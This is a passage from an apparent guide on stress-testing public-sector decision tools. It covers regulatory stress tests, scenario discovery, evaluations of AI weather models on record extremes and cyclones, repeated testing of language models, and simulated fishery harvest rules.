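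A team can also raise one stressor in steps until something fails, as the test of university AI policies did. The PRA suggests removing more resources at once, or removing one for longer. In the flood example, a gauge failure by day causes a late evacuation only if more than 6 hours are lost, while at night the limit is 4 hours. Knowing these two limits is more useful than knowing that the system passed one test, especially when people disagree about how bad a storm could plausibly get. The team has to keep raising the stressor past the point of failure to find them, and the PRA expects firms to run some scenarios in which they anticipate exceeding their limits.

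Raising one stressor at a time can still miss a combination like the one above. *Reverse stress testing* starts with an unacceptable outcome and works back to the smallest disturbance that causes it. For the flood service, the outcome is that residents have less than 6 hours to leave, and testers look for any set of delays that adds up to more than 6 hours.

The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* rule requires banks to identify circumstances that would make their business plans unviable, assess how likely those circumstances are, and act if the risk is too high. Under the PRA's guidance of the same name, a bank fails when the market loses confidence in it, which may happen well before it runs out of money. By analogy, a flood service has failed once residents stop acting on its warnings, even if all its equipment works. The guidance also tells banks to consider how much time they would have to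 react, since a remedy that takes a month would come too late in a crisis that unfolds in a day.

Info-gap theory, a method for making decisions under severe uncertainty, provides a way to define the "smallest" disturbance when disturbances have different units. Let *R(q, u)* be the result of plan *q* under conditions *u*, and let *r* be the pass mark. The plan's robustness is the largest deviation α from the best estimate of conditions within which *R(q, u)* ≥ *r* always holds. Any disturbance that makes the plan fail is therefore larger than α. If the three flood delays grow from zero in proportion to one another, the service meets its pass mark until they reach 6/7, or about 86%, of their sizes in the example.

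Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013), in *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, point out that this method has a weakness because it searches outwards from a best estimate that may be badly wrong. In their study of sole and plaice in the English Channel, they instead covered a wide range of conditions by varying 81 inputs to a fishery model by up to 50% in either direction (with one exception). They then simulated ten years of fishing under catch limits and checked whether at least 8,000 tonnes of spawning fish of each species remained in the eastern Channel.

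With management close to the rules of the time, sole met the goal in at least 99% of simulations within either of two sets of limits. In the first, fish weight was at most 32% below expectations and the number of young fish joining the stock fell by at most 12%. In the second, the limits were 24% and 22%. A 30% fall in weight or a 15% fall in young fish would therefore be tolerable alone, but the two together are outside both sets of limits. These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because the researchers warn that a 50% range is probably too wide for fish weight, which naturally varies little, and may exaggerate its importance.

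### Letting a simulation find the scenario

The fishery study ran many simulations and then looked for what the failures had in common. Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty call this *scenario discovery*. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model links actions to consequences.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND, an American research organisation, tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan. The plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling seven times as much water, and took no account of climate change. RAND simulated it in 200 futures with different climates, costs and rates of progress. The agency decided that the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the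 original estimate. It failed in about 120 futures.

A statistical search then found that only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The scenario therefore combines rainfall at least 10% lower, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency could also test remedies against the same 200 futures. Checking supply against demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30. The version the agency chose, with extra recycling and storage, failed in 25.

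These figures are not probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures does not have a 60% chance of failing, because nobody claimed to know how likely each future was.

Analysts usually do the search with an algorithm called PRIM. It begins with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims away a thin slice, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the rest. Analysts judge the resulting scenario by its *density*, the share of its futures that fail, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that it includes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated floods end in a late evacuation, and 80 of the 1,000 fit the description "at night, with gauges out for over three hours". If 60 of those 80 end in a late evacuation, density is 75% and coverage is 60%. A tester who rehearsed only that scenario would miss the other 40 failures.

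*REDS* (2019), which proposes an improved algorithm, criticises PRIM because PRIM's results can change considerably from one sample of simulations to another. Running the search repeatedly on slightly different samples shows how stable the results are. Gasche and colleagues tested their own method similarly by rebuilding each result 500 times, using 95% of the data each time.

PRIM also sets a separate limit on each factor, which fits the flood example badly because the outcome there depends on the sum of the delays. Analysts can instead search on combined factors, such as total hours lost. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, found in experiments that people preferred such combinations mainly when the factors were similar in kind. A total of several delays would meet that condition, unlike a combination of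 rainfall and staff sickness. The experts they interviewed found scenarios written by hand easier to understand and better for deciding what to study, but found computed ones better for comparing options.

Defining a decision-support system's failure relative to the fallback is also useful. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a search for conditions in which the preferred policy does worse than its alternatives. Some floods would defeat any forecasting method, so a public body learns more from finding those in which its forecasters would do better without the model, because it can write a rule for when to switch the model off.

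### Setting the pass mark

British banks and insurers must set a limit much like a pass mark. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines an "impact tolerance" as the most disruption to an important service that a firm can tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other units such as the volume of interrupted payments. To find it, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for one day, then two, and so on until the harm becomes unacceptable. The limit has to hold at peak times, and the firm sets it regardless of the disruption's cause or likelihood.

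The pass mark should not depend on what caused the disruption or how likely it was. A tenant with no savings runs out of rent money on the same day whether a cyberattack or a spilled coffee stopped the payment. Likelihood matters later, when the organisation decides which failures to spend money on preventing. A bank does have to assess likelihood in a reverse stress test, but that exercise has a different purpose.

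The team should set the pass mark before the test because almost any result looks tolerable to someone who needs the project to go ahead. If the flood service achieves 5 hours against a mark of 6, its managers may argue that most residents could leave in 4.5. They may be right. If so, they should correct the mark using evidence from actual evacuations, record the change and run the test again.

Someone who would have to answer for the harm should set the pass mark. The PRA requires a firm's board to approve its tolerances and review them regularly. In both simulations above, the mark came from outside the modelling team. The water agency chose its own cost limit, and the 8,000 tonnes came from the international body that advises on fish stocks. A software supplier will prefer a mark that its product can reach. For the flood service, whoever would have to explain a late warning to residents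 should set the mark, with advice from people who know how long it takes to empty a care home.

A pass mark may protect the institution instead of the public. In the PRA's example, a disruption at a firm that holds securities for customers harms the customers after six hours but threatens the firm only after eight. The gap may be much wider for a public body, because a family can go hungry for weeks before the agency is in trouble. A public body should base its pass marks on the earlier point.

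A pass mark that counts only uptime can also do damage by rewarding staff for keeping a faulty system running. The PRA recognises that suspending a service is sometimes less harmful than continuing it with unreliable data. On the invented scenario card, a caseworker who switches off the tool on day 3 and decides claims by hand should be able to pass.

Some scenarios will be beyond any reasonable preparation. The PRA does not expect firms to stay within their limits if, for example, the power or telecommunications networks are down, but it does expect the board to judge whether failing in a given scenario is acceptable and to be able to explain why. Similarly, if a town could not be evacuated in time after a dam broke without warning, its officials should not lower the pass mark to hide that.

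### Scenarios only their authors could imagine

A team can test only the disasters it has thought of. Van Loo adds that people avoid thinking about frightening events and underestimate unlikely ones, and that agencies left to themselves often design exercises that hide their own weaknesses. He suggests creating senior posts for people whose job is to imagine what could go wrong, and adding oversight from outside the agency.

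Outsiders can write scenarios that come close to real disasters. The year before Hurricane Katrina, a contractor working for FEMA, the American disaster agency, wrote a scenario in which a hurricane struck New Orleans, dropped 20 inches of rain and left 1.1 million people homeless. Katrina brought 18 inches and left a million homeless. But FEMA cut the exercise's funding after it began and dropped the question of what to do if water breached the levees, so nobody rehearsed a response. Outside oversight should therefore cover the scenarios an agency drops as well as those it writes.

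A success like this is weak evidence that futurists can predict disasters, since people remember the scenarios that came true and forget the rest. Van Loo expects that most unusual scenarios will not happen as written. The exercise would have been worth finishing even if Katrina had missed the city, because levees can fail in other storms.

Simulation widens the search for disruption scenarios, but only within the factors built into the model. A fishery model with no variable for forged catch reports cannot simulate forgery. The results also depend on the range of values tested for each factor. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of these owners' losses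 that Congress would cover from 0 to 100% and found that renewal would save money across most of the range. This is RAND's own account of its work, but it makes sense to vary an unknown number rather than assume it is zero.

An easier remedy is to go through the operating plan, underline every assumption that must hold for the plan to work, and write a card for each. For example, the assumption that the duty officer can reach the approver by telephone takes a minute to find and is easy to test.

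Cards can also leave out the cause of a disruption. "No forecast for 24 hours" covers a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier, a flooded server room and causes nobody has thought of. This works less well for errors, because a forecast can be wrong in many more ways than it can be missing, and the card writers still have to decide which wrong forecasts to try.

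## Testing the model on extreme, missing and changed inputs

The least expensive stress tests run the model on stored cases, before anyone depends on its advice. Weather forecasting best shows how these tests work and how they mislead, because it has decades of records and forecasts can be checked within days.

Physics-based forecasting models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. AI weather models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere based on observations. The AI models now match or beat the physics-based ones on average and run far faster. However, warnings depend on forecasting rare weather, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers disagreed about how well AI models do this.

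### Splitting the data by time

Developers hold some cases back from training and test the model on them. If they choose these cases at random, the test is too easy. The weather at noon closely resembles the weather at 6 a.m., so a model trained on one can nearly copy it to forecast the other. Similarly, a household's March welfare claim might go into the training data and its almost identical April claim into the test. A random split also hides change over time. In Amsterdam, for example, the people who later applied for welfare differed from those in a welfare model's training data.

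It is better to train on earlier years and test on later ones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, did this with WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. They used 2022 data to settle every design choice, then tested the model on 2023, 2024 and, for two ocean basins, 2025. For each test year, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, as an agency using it might do. A team that keeps adjusting its design after seeing the test results is in effect fitting the model to the test data.

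### Holding out the worst events

The later years may not include any event worse than those in the training data, so testers can remove the worst events from that data and test how well the model forecasts them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 versions of an AI model called FourCastNet, five on each of five sets of data:

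- all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015;
- the same data without any moment at which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes;
- a set of the same reduced size, from which they had removed moments at random but kept the strong cyclones;
- two sets without strong cyclones in one ocean only, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

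They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and Category 5 corresponds to about 970 hPa or less. The models trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. For the models trained without strong cyclones, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken.

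The third set shows that the missing storms were the cause, not the smaller amount of data. All three groups of models were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, so a test of average skill would have missed the problem. Nothing in the forecasts revealed it either. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in a day in 2023, and the models trained without strong storms confidently forecast a much weaker hurricane.

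Training data from other regions helped if the storms there got their energy in the same way. Models whose training data included strong cyclones from other oceans did much better, and in the western Pacific they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13 storms. Data on winter storms outside the tropics did not help, because these storms can have equally low pressure but get their energy differently. By analogy, a flood service with no severe flood on record might use data from a similar river, but probably not from a coast.

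This experiment tests how well a method learns rather than how well an agency's own model performs, since that model would normally train on every storm available. It covers only one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to behave similarly, but call this speculation. An agency that buys a finished model cannot retrain it, so it would have to ask the supplier to run this test.

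### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for events outside the models' training data without retraining the models. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

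Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast range in both 2020 and 2018. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers concluded that AI models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather.

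Part of this pattern comes from the training objective and the choice of test days. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, the model forecasts 39°C and so predicts no record, despite an even chance of one. HRES computes a single possible future, so it would forecast 42°C about half the time. Testing only on days when a record fell makes HRES look better, because its false alarms on other days aren't counted.

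Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that even a perfect forecast of the average would underestimate larger records by more, so the growing errors do not prove that AI models cannot extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues knew that testing only on observed extremes can mislead, so they also ran tests that counted false alarms, and HRES still beat the AI models. The objection does not apply to the FourCastNet experiment, whose models differed only in the weather data used to train them.

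### Misses and false alarms

Zhang then joined a team that scored one set of forecasts in several ways. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. Their published rates for heat convert into these counts for every 1,000 records that actually occurred:

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
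|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES generally came first on a score that covered only the records that occurred. It was considerably worse than every AI model at longer ranges on another score, which penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

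The better model depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as *c* false alarms, the total harm, counted in false alarms, is 990 + 469*c* for HRES and 112 + 732*c* for Aurora. HRES is the better choice when a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That is likely for a warning that sends volunteers to check on elderly neighbours, but less clear for one that closes every school. The agency should choose the ratio when it sets the pass mark.

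Biegert and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast an extreme. An agency using Aurora could therefore miss fewer extremes by issuing a warning when the model's forecast comes close to the record, but it would also issue more false alarms.

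### Models that forecast a range

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures called members. In the example above, about half the members would show 42°C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on the heat records of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on the forecast range. For Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, although WeatherNext 2 still scored better on measures that also count false alarms. An agency should therefore compare a new model with the corrected version of its old one.

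How well AI weather models perform also depends on the kind of extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles were better than the European ensemble at forecasting heat and cold records at almost every range. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, which produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble, was better than physics-based models at predicting cyclone tracks overall but worse when a storm turned suddenly.

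*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. For 2025, it compared the European ensemble with two Google DeepMind models, including FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the European ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms scored. But FGN underestimated peak winds in the first several days of its forecasts, while the European ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

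These winds may be too weak because the training data, ERA5, underestimates cyclone winds. Results from WeatherNext Cyclones support this explanation. Its developers used FGN's approach but also trained the model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In three-day forecasts, its average wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American physics-based model. This is the developer's own evaluation, although American and British government forecasters were among its authors.

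The newer results do not refute the FourCastNet experiment, because FGN learned from decades of data that included strong cyclones, which Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove. FGN's success shows that a model trained on such examples can locate new storms well, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a kind of storm absent from its training data.

### The twelve storms left out

Chalumeau and colleagues scored a storm only if at least 10 of each model's 49 members contained it at five or more of the same forecast times. Twelve of the 53 storms from 2025 did not meet this condition, so the 90% figure describes only storms that every model produced reasonably often.

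FGN won on about 37 of the 41 storms compared. Its share of all 53 storms would have been about 70% if it had lost on the 12 excluded storms, and 92% if it had won on them all. Excluding them probably didn't favor FGN much, because across all 53 storms an average of 79% of its ensemble members contained the storm, compared with 66% for the European ensemble. But the excluded storms may well be the ones that were hardest to foresee, which a warning service would most like to know about. The benchmark also includes only cyclones that formed, so it cannot show how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

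A public body should report the cases it leaves out and, where possible, count a missing answer as a failure. If a benefits tool crashes on a quarter of complicated claims, its accuracy on the rest does little to help the applicants whose claims it failed to process.

### What a clean record proves

If a model had handled all 41 storms without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. If the storms are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^41, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%.

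| Independent events without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most towns have few severe floods on record, so a local flood service is often near the top of this table. It can add events from similar rivers, but it should not count the same event more than once. The 162,751 heat records of 2020 amount to far fewer independent tests, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days. The calculation also assumes that future events will come from the same mix as past ones, which is doubtful in a changing climate.

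### Missing, late and altered inputs

A model can also fail in ordinary conditions because its data are incomplete. To test this, the team takes past cases, deletes one input at a time and runs the model again. It then deletes groups of inputs that a single event could make unavailable. For each run, the team records how much the advice changes and whether the system shows the user that data are missing. Many programs fill gaps with a default value without warning the user. If a benefits tool replaces a missing income with zero, everyone affected looks poor, and if it uses the average income, the poorest look better off than they are.

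Tests that delete input data should follow the pattern of real failures. In a hypothetical river network with ten gauges, deleting a random tenth of a year's readings might hardly affect the forecasts, because most days are calm and the other gauges make up for the loss. Deleting the readings from the three upstream gauges for the six hours before each flood peak is a much harder test, and a more realistic one if floods damage gauges.

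Late data need a separate test because stored records are usually more complete than what staff had at the time. For example, Zhang and colleagues explain that ERA5's estimate of the weather at noon includes observations made up to nine hours later. An AI model that starts from that estimate in a test gets information that a live forecaster would not have yet. WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts become available about 6.5 hours after the time they start from, so Alet and colleagues mostly scored forecasts started six hours earlier, corrected with the latest observations of the storm. A welfare office has the same problem when employers correct payroll records weeks later. To test what its tool would have advised on a given day, it needs copies of the records as they stood that day.

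Finally, the tester changes inputs in ways that still look normal, such as switching pounds to pence, repeating a gauge's last reading, or supplying a file that covers the wrong period. HMRC's unplanned five-year search of travel records was one such change. An automatic check that rejected trips older than 12 months would probably have caught it on the first day.

### Synthetic extremes

Because severe events are rare, researchers also create artificial ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) altered data on the weather before Hurricane Fiona, which hit Canada in 2022, to produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the American coast in 2012. A "gray swan" is a plausible event that nobody has yet observed.

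They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a learned component and allows researchers to calculate how each change to the starting weather affects the forecast. Starting from the real weather of 22 September 2022, they looked for changes that would minimise

*J* = (forecast − target)² + *a* × (size of the changes) + *b* × (sudden jumps in the first hour).

The forecast is a measure of pressure two days later near where Sandy came ashore, and the target is an extremely low value. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what happened, and the third suppresses unrealistic noise. The computer ran the forecast, calculated which small changes to the starting weather would reduce *J*, made them and repeated this 1,000 times.

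With unchanged inputs, the model produced a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. With the changed inputs, the storm turned west and reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, making it much stronger than Sandy, which reached 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to this storm. A targeted search can therefore find a dangerous case that a large random sample misses.

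The storm's severity depends on *a*, a number the researchers chose. Making *a* five times larger gives a storm of about 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gives 896 hPa. The cold air that merged with the altered hurricane reached −22°C about 5.5 kilometres up, while the coldest reading at one Virginia weather station for that date and hour since 1963 is −21°C. The scenario is therefore near the limit of what people have measured, but we cannot infer from this how likely it is.

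The altered storm could also be physically wrong. NeuralGCM's grid cells were up to 300 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and the storm in its unaltered forecast was about 40 hPa weaker than the real Fiona. On a finer grid, the altered storm reached 929 hPa instead of 919. The similar result is reassuring, but the finer version is still NeuralGCM and may share its faults. A search for the worst outcome could find an error in the model as easily as a real danger, so testers should also run the altered weather through an independent physics-based model.

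Testers should also check more than one physical relationship, because a simulated storm may pass one check and fail another. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms had a realistic link between low pressure and strong wind, even though both were too weak. But Sun and colleagues found that the forces within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre did not balance as they should in FourCastNet's forecasts, even when the models had been trained on strong cyclones.

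Testers can use synthetic storms to check whether a warning system reacts at all. These storms do not count towards the 299 events in the table above, because nobody knows how often they would occur or what would really have happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. This may improve a model, but testers then need different simulated extremes for the test.

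Synthetic cases are easier to check when a welfare office uses a rule engine, because the law determines the right answer. A tester can invent a grandmother who cares for two children at a shared address and work out what she should receive. But for a model that predicts neglect or fraud, an invented family has no true outcome, so the tester can check only whether the score changes sensibly when one detail changes.

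### Repeating the tests after every update

A team should rerun the same tests whenever the model, its settings or its data sources change. Programmers call this *regression testing*. The set should include ordinary cases, the worst past events, cases with missing inputs and every case where the system has failed in use.

The team should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose an update to a benefits tool corrects 30 of 1,000 test cases and introduces errors in 20 others. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if those 20 cases all involve people who have just left prison, the agency should not install the update.

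When testing an updated model, everything except the update has to stay the same. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored forecasts from 2020 and found that the ranking of models could reverse when only the data used as the truth changed. Chalumeau and colleagues could not say how much fine-tuning had improved the AI models between their two test periods, partly because the European ensemble they used for comparison had also changed.

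Running a few dozen fixed cases every night would reveal many of a supplier's unannounced updates by the next morning. The agency should keep some cases secret, since a supplier that knows them all can tune its product to pass. The agency should add new cases each year but report the old ones separately, so that scores stay comparable from year to year.

### Running a language model more than once

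Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same case can produce different advice on different runs. If a tool that summarises housing applications leaves out an applicant's disability in one run out of ten, a tester who runs the case once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%).

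Running 41 applications ten times each gives 410 summaries but still covers only 41 applicants, so repeated runs do not replace a variety of cases. The tester should therefore report how many cases the tool gets right on every run, alongside its average. For example, a tool that is right 90% of the time may always fail on the same tenth of cases, such as applications with handwritten letters, which staff can handle themselves. Another tool with the same average may fail at random on any case. It will get only about 35% of cases right on all ten runs, and staff cannot tell in advance which summaries to check.

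The tests should use the same settings and instructions as the live service. Suppliers often let users reduce the randomness in a tool's answers, but a tool that always gives the same answer to identical inputs may still give a different one when an applicant writes "my flat flooded" instead of "my home was damaged by water". The tester should rephrase each case and change the order of its documents, neither of which should affect the result.

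An agency will probably have to write these cases itself, especially for AI agents, because of the gap in evaluations that Rystrøm and colleagues point out. Before anyone runs the tool, caseworkers can list the facts that each summary must include. Otherwise, the person marking a fluent summary may decide that the disability it left out was not important.

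## Simulating the decision rule together with the world it changes

Rerunning a model on stored cases works well when its advice has no effect on what it predicts, as with a flood forecast, which does not change the rainfall. A fishing quota changes how many fish are left to breed, and therefore the stock measured the next year. Past records contain only the consequences of the quotas officials set, so a tester cannot use them to see what ten years of different quotas would have done.

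Benefit systems can have the same problem. Suppose two districts both overpay 5% of claims, and an agency makes 800 of its 1,000 checks in the northern one. It finds 40 overpayments in the north and 10 in the south. A model that learns from these counts will rate the north as four times as risky and send even more checks there. The model will also look accurate when tested, because the test data come from the same checks.

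Fisheries scientists deal with this by simulating the decision rule and the fishery together over decades. They call the method *management strategy evaluation* (MSE).

### A fishery inside a computer

Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016), in *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*, used MSE to compare four ways of managing overfished stocks. Their program repeats a cycle:

1. A model of births, growth and deaths produces the true stock, which the simulated managers never see.
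2. The program generates the data that managers would have, such as catch records, with random errors and bias.
3. Every three years, a simulated assessment estimates the size of the stock from those data.
4. A rule turns the estimate into an allowed catch.
5. The boats catch somewhat more or less than the rule allows.
6. The remaining fish breed, and the cycle starts again.

Benson and colleagues simulated every combination of six kinds of fish and four management methods 300 times. Each run covered 90 years and began with a stock at 6–12% of its unfished size. They then compared how soon the stocks recovered and how much the boats caught in the meantime.

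### The 40-10 rule

One of the four was the "40-10" rule, which the Pacific Fishery Management Council, a regional American body, has accepted. Managers allow fishing at the full rate if they estimate the stock at more than 40% of its unfished size, and no fishing if they estimate it at less than 10%. In between, the rate rises in a straight line:

rate = full rate × (estimated stock as a share of unfished stock − 10%) / 30%

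In an invented fishery, the unfished stock is 100,000 tonnes, the full catch rate is 20% a year and the true stock is 20,000 tonnes. If the assessment is accurate, the rule sets the rate at one third of 20%, or about 6.7%, which allows a catch of about 1,333 tonnes. If the assessment puts the stock at 30,000 tonnes, the rate doubles to about 13.3%, and managers apply it to the 30,000 tonnes and allow a catch of 4,000 tonnes. That is three times the catch the rule should produce, and it takes the full 20% of the true stock when the rule should be protecting it.

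An overestimate of 50% triples the catch because the estimate enters the calculation twice, once in the rate and once in the tonnage. For a healthy stock, where the rate no longer changes with the estimate, the same overestimate would raise the catch by only 50%.

The damage over several years depends on how the fish breed. Suppose the stock grows each year by 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock / 100,000), before fishing, and every assessment is 50% too high.

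| | Accurate assessment | Assessment always 50% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Catch in year 1 | 1,333 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| Stock after five years | 40,200 tonnes | 26,000 tonnes |
| Catch in year 6 | 8,000 tonnes | 7,500 tonnes |
| Stock in the long run | 50,000 tonnes | 26,300 tonnes |
| Yearly catch in the long run | 10,000 tonnes | 7,800 tonnes |

For the first five years, the boats catch more under the faulty assessment than they would under an accurate one, and the estimated stock rises every year. From the sixth year on they catch less, and the stock never fully recovers. A test of a single year's quota would show the error in the catch but not this lasting loss.

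The 40-10 rule may still be better than the alternatives. With the same overestimate, a fixed rate of 15% would allow a catch of 4,500 tonnes in the first year, compared with 4,000 under the 40-10 rule. In Benson and colleagues' simulations, which included assessment errors, the 40-10 rule gave all six kinds of fish the best chance of recovering within 10 years and within 40. Average catches over the 40 years were similar to those under the other methods, because boats caught less early on and more later.

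### What the boats do with a quota

Imperfect compliance can matter more than the choice of rule. In *Evaluating the fishery and ecological consequences* (2018), Mackinson, Platts and colleagues tested a proposed European plan for North Sea cod, haddock and other species that boats catch together. They simulated 20 years of each strategy on 1,000 versions of an ecosystem model with 69 groups of organisms.

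A boat that catches several species at once will use up its quota for one of them first. The crew can then stop fishing, try to avoid that species, or carry on and throw the extra fish overboard. This choice affected the results far more than the choice among four harvest rules. Cod recovered only if the boats stopped. If crews kept throwing fish away, the risk of cod falling below the danger limit was over 60%.

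Port records would not have shown that fishing exceeded its target. In simulations with discarding, landed fish alone put fishing above the target in under 10% of runs. When Mackinson and colleagues included the fish thrown overboard, total fishing exceeded the target in almost every run. A welfare office that counts only the errors its reviewers record could similarly miss a problem.

### A cod stock that no strategy could guarantee

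Management strategy evaluation (MSE) usually gives more weight to futures that experts consider more plausible. In *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024) dropped the weights because experts often cannot agree on them. They simulated North Sea cod from 2030 to 2100 in 40,000 runs, varying how well cod breed, how much warm water harms their young, how fast the sea warms and how much people fish. Each fishing strategy set the yearly catch at either a fixed tonnage or a fixed share of the stock. They then used scenario discovery to find what the successful runs had in common.

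A run succeeded if, in every year, the spawning stock was at least 97,800 tonnes and fishing pressure stayed within its limit. No strategy succeeded in all runs. Even the lightest strategies tested, catching 400 tonnes a year or 0.02% of the stock, succeeded in only 68% and 70% of runs respectively. Uncertainty about breeding mattered about as much as the amount of fishing, and more than the emissions scenario.

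If nearly a third of runs fail with almost no fishing, those failures reflect the simulated sea and the strict pass mark rather than the strategy. Near-zero fishing is therefore a fairer baseline than a perfect score. From that baseline, the risk of missing a target rose slowly to about 50% at a harvest rate of 20%, then jumped to nearly 100% at 25%. With fixed tonnages, the risk grew with the catch, without such a clear threshold.

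The study also didn't test rules like 40-10, which cut the rate of fishing when the stock shrinks. Conradt and colleagues left such rules out for technical reasons and think they are probably the most resilient kind. They also assumed perfect data and compliance, and describe their work as a preliminary to a full MSE. A rule that responds to the stock might do considerably better than the fixed strategies, although it could hardly help in the runs that failed even with almost no fishing.

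### Harvest rules that a neural network learned

In MSE, analysts normally come up with the candidate rules themselves, so they can miss a better one. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) had a neural network develop its own rule by trial and error. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Walleye occasionally have an enormous breeding year, and the simulation included one in 2.5% of years. Training the network on 6 million simulated years took under two hours.

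The researchers then ran each rule in 500 simulations of 1,000 years. When the goal was the largest total catch, the network scored 250 and a well-tuned simple rule, similar in shape to 40-10, scored 253, which is well within the random variation between runs. When only large "trophy" fish counted, a network that also used the average weight of the fish scored 127, while the best simple rule scored 96. The network closed the fishery after a year when many fish were born, waited until those fish were roughly 10 to 15 years old, then took about 75% of the stock at once.

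An agency whose goal is total catch therefore has little reason to replace a rule anyone can read with a network. The 30% gain for trophy fishing is more interesting, but the researchers trained and tested the network in the same simulated lakes, where survey errors were typically about 10%, with no bias, and boats caught exactly what the rule specified. Taking 75% of the stock based on a survey that was 50% too high would be a much more serious mistake than the one in the 40-10 example. Before an agency relies on such a rule, testers should run it in models that differ from the one it learned in.

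The learning method matters too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another simulated fishery, in which a method that learned purely from experience did far worse than one that first estimated how the fish stock behaves.

### Rival versions of the sea

All these results depend on how closely the simulated sea resembles the real one. Conradt and colleagues cite "Ignorance disguised as mathematics?", a 2009 critique of MSE by Rochet and Rice. If the modellers misunderstand how cod breed, thousands of runs will repeat the error and make it look precise.

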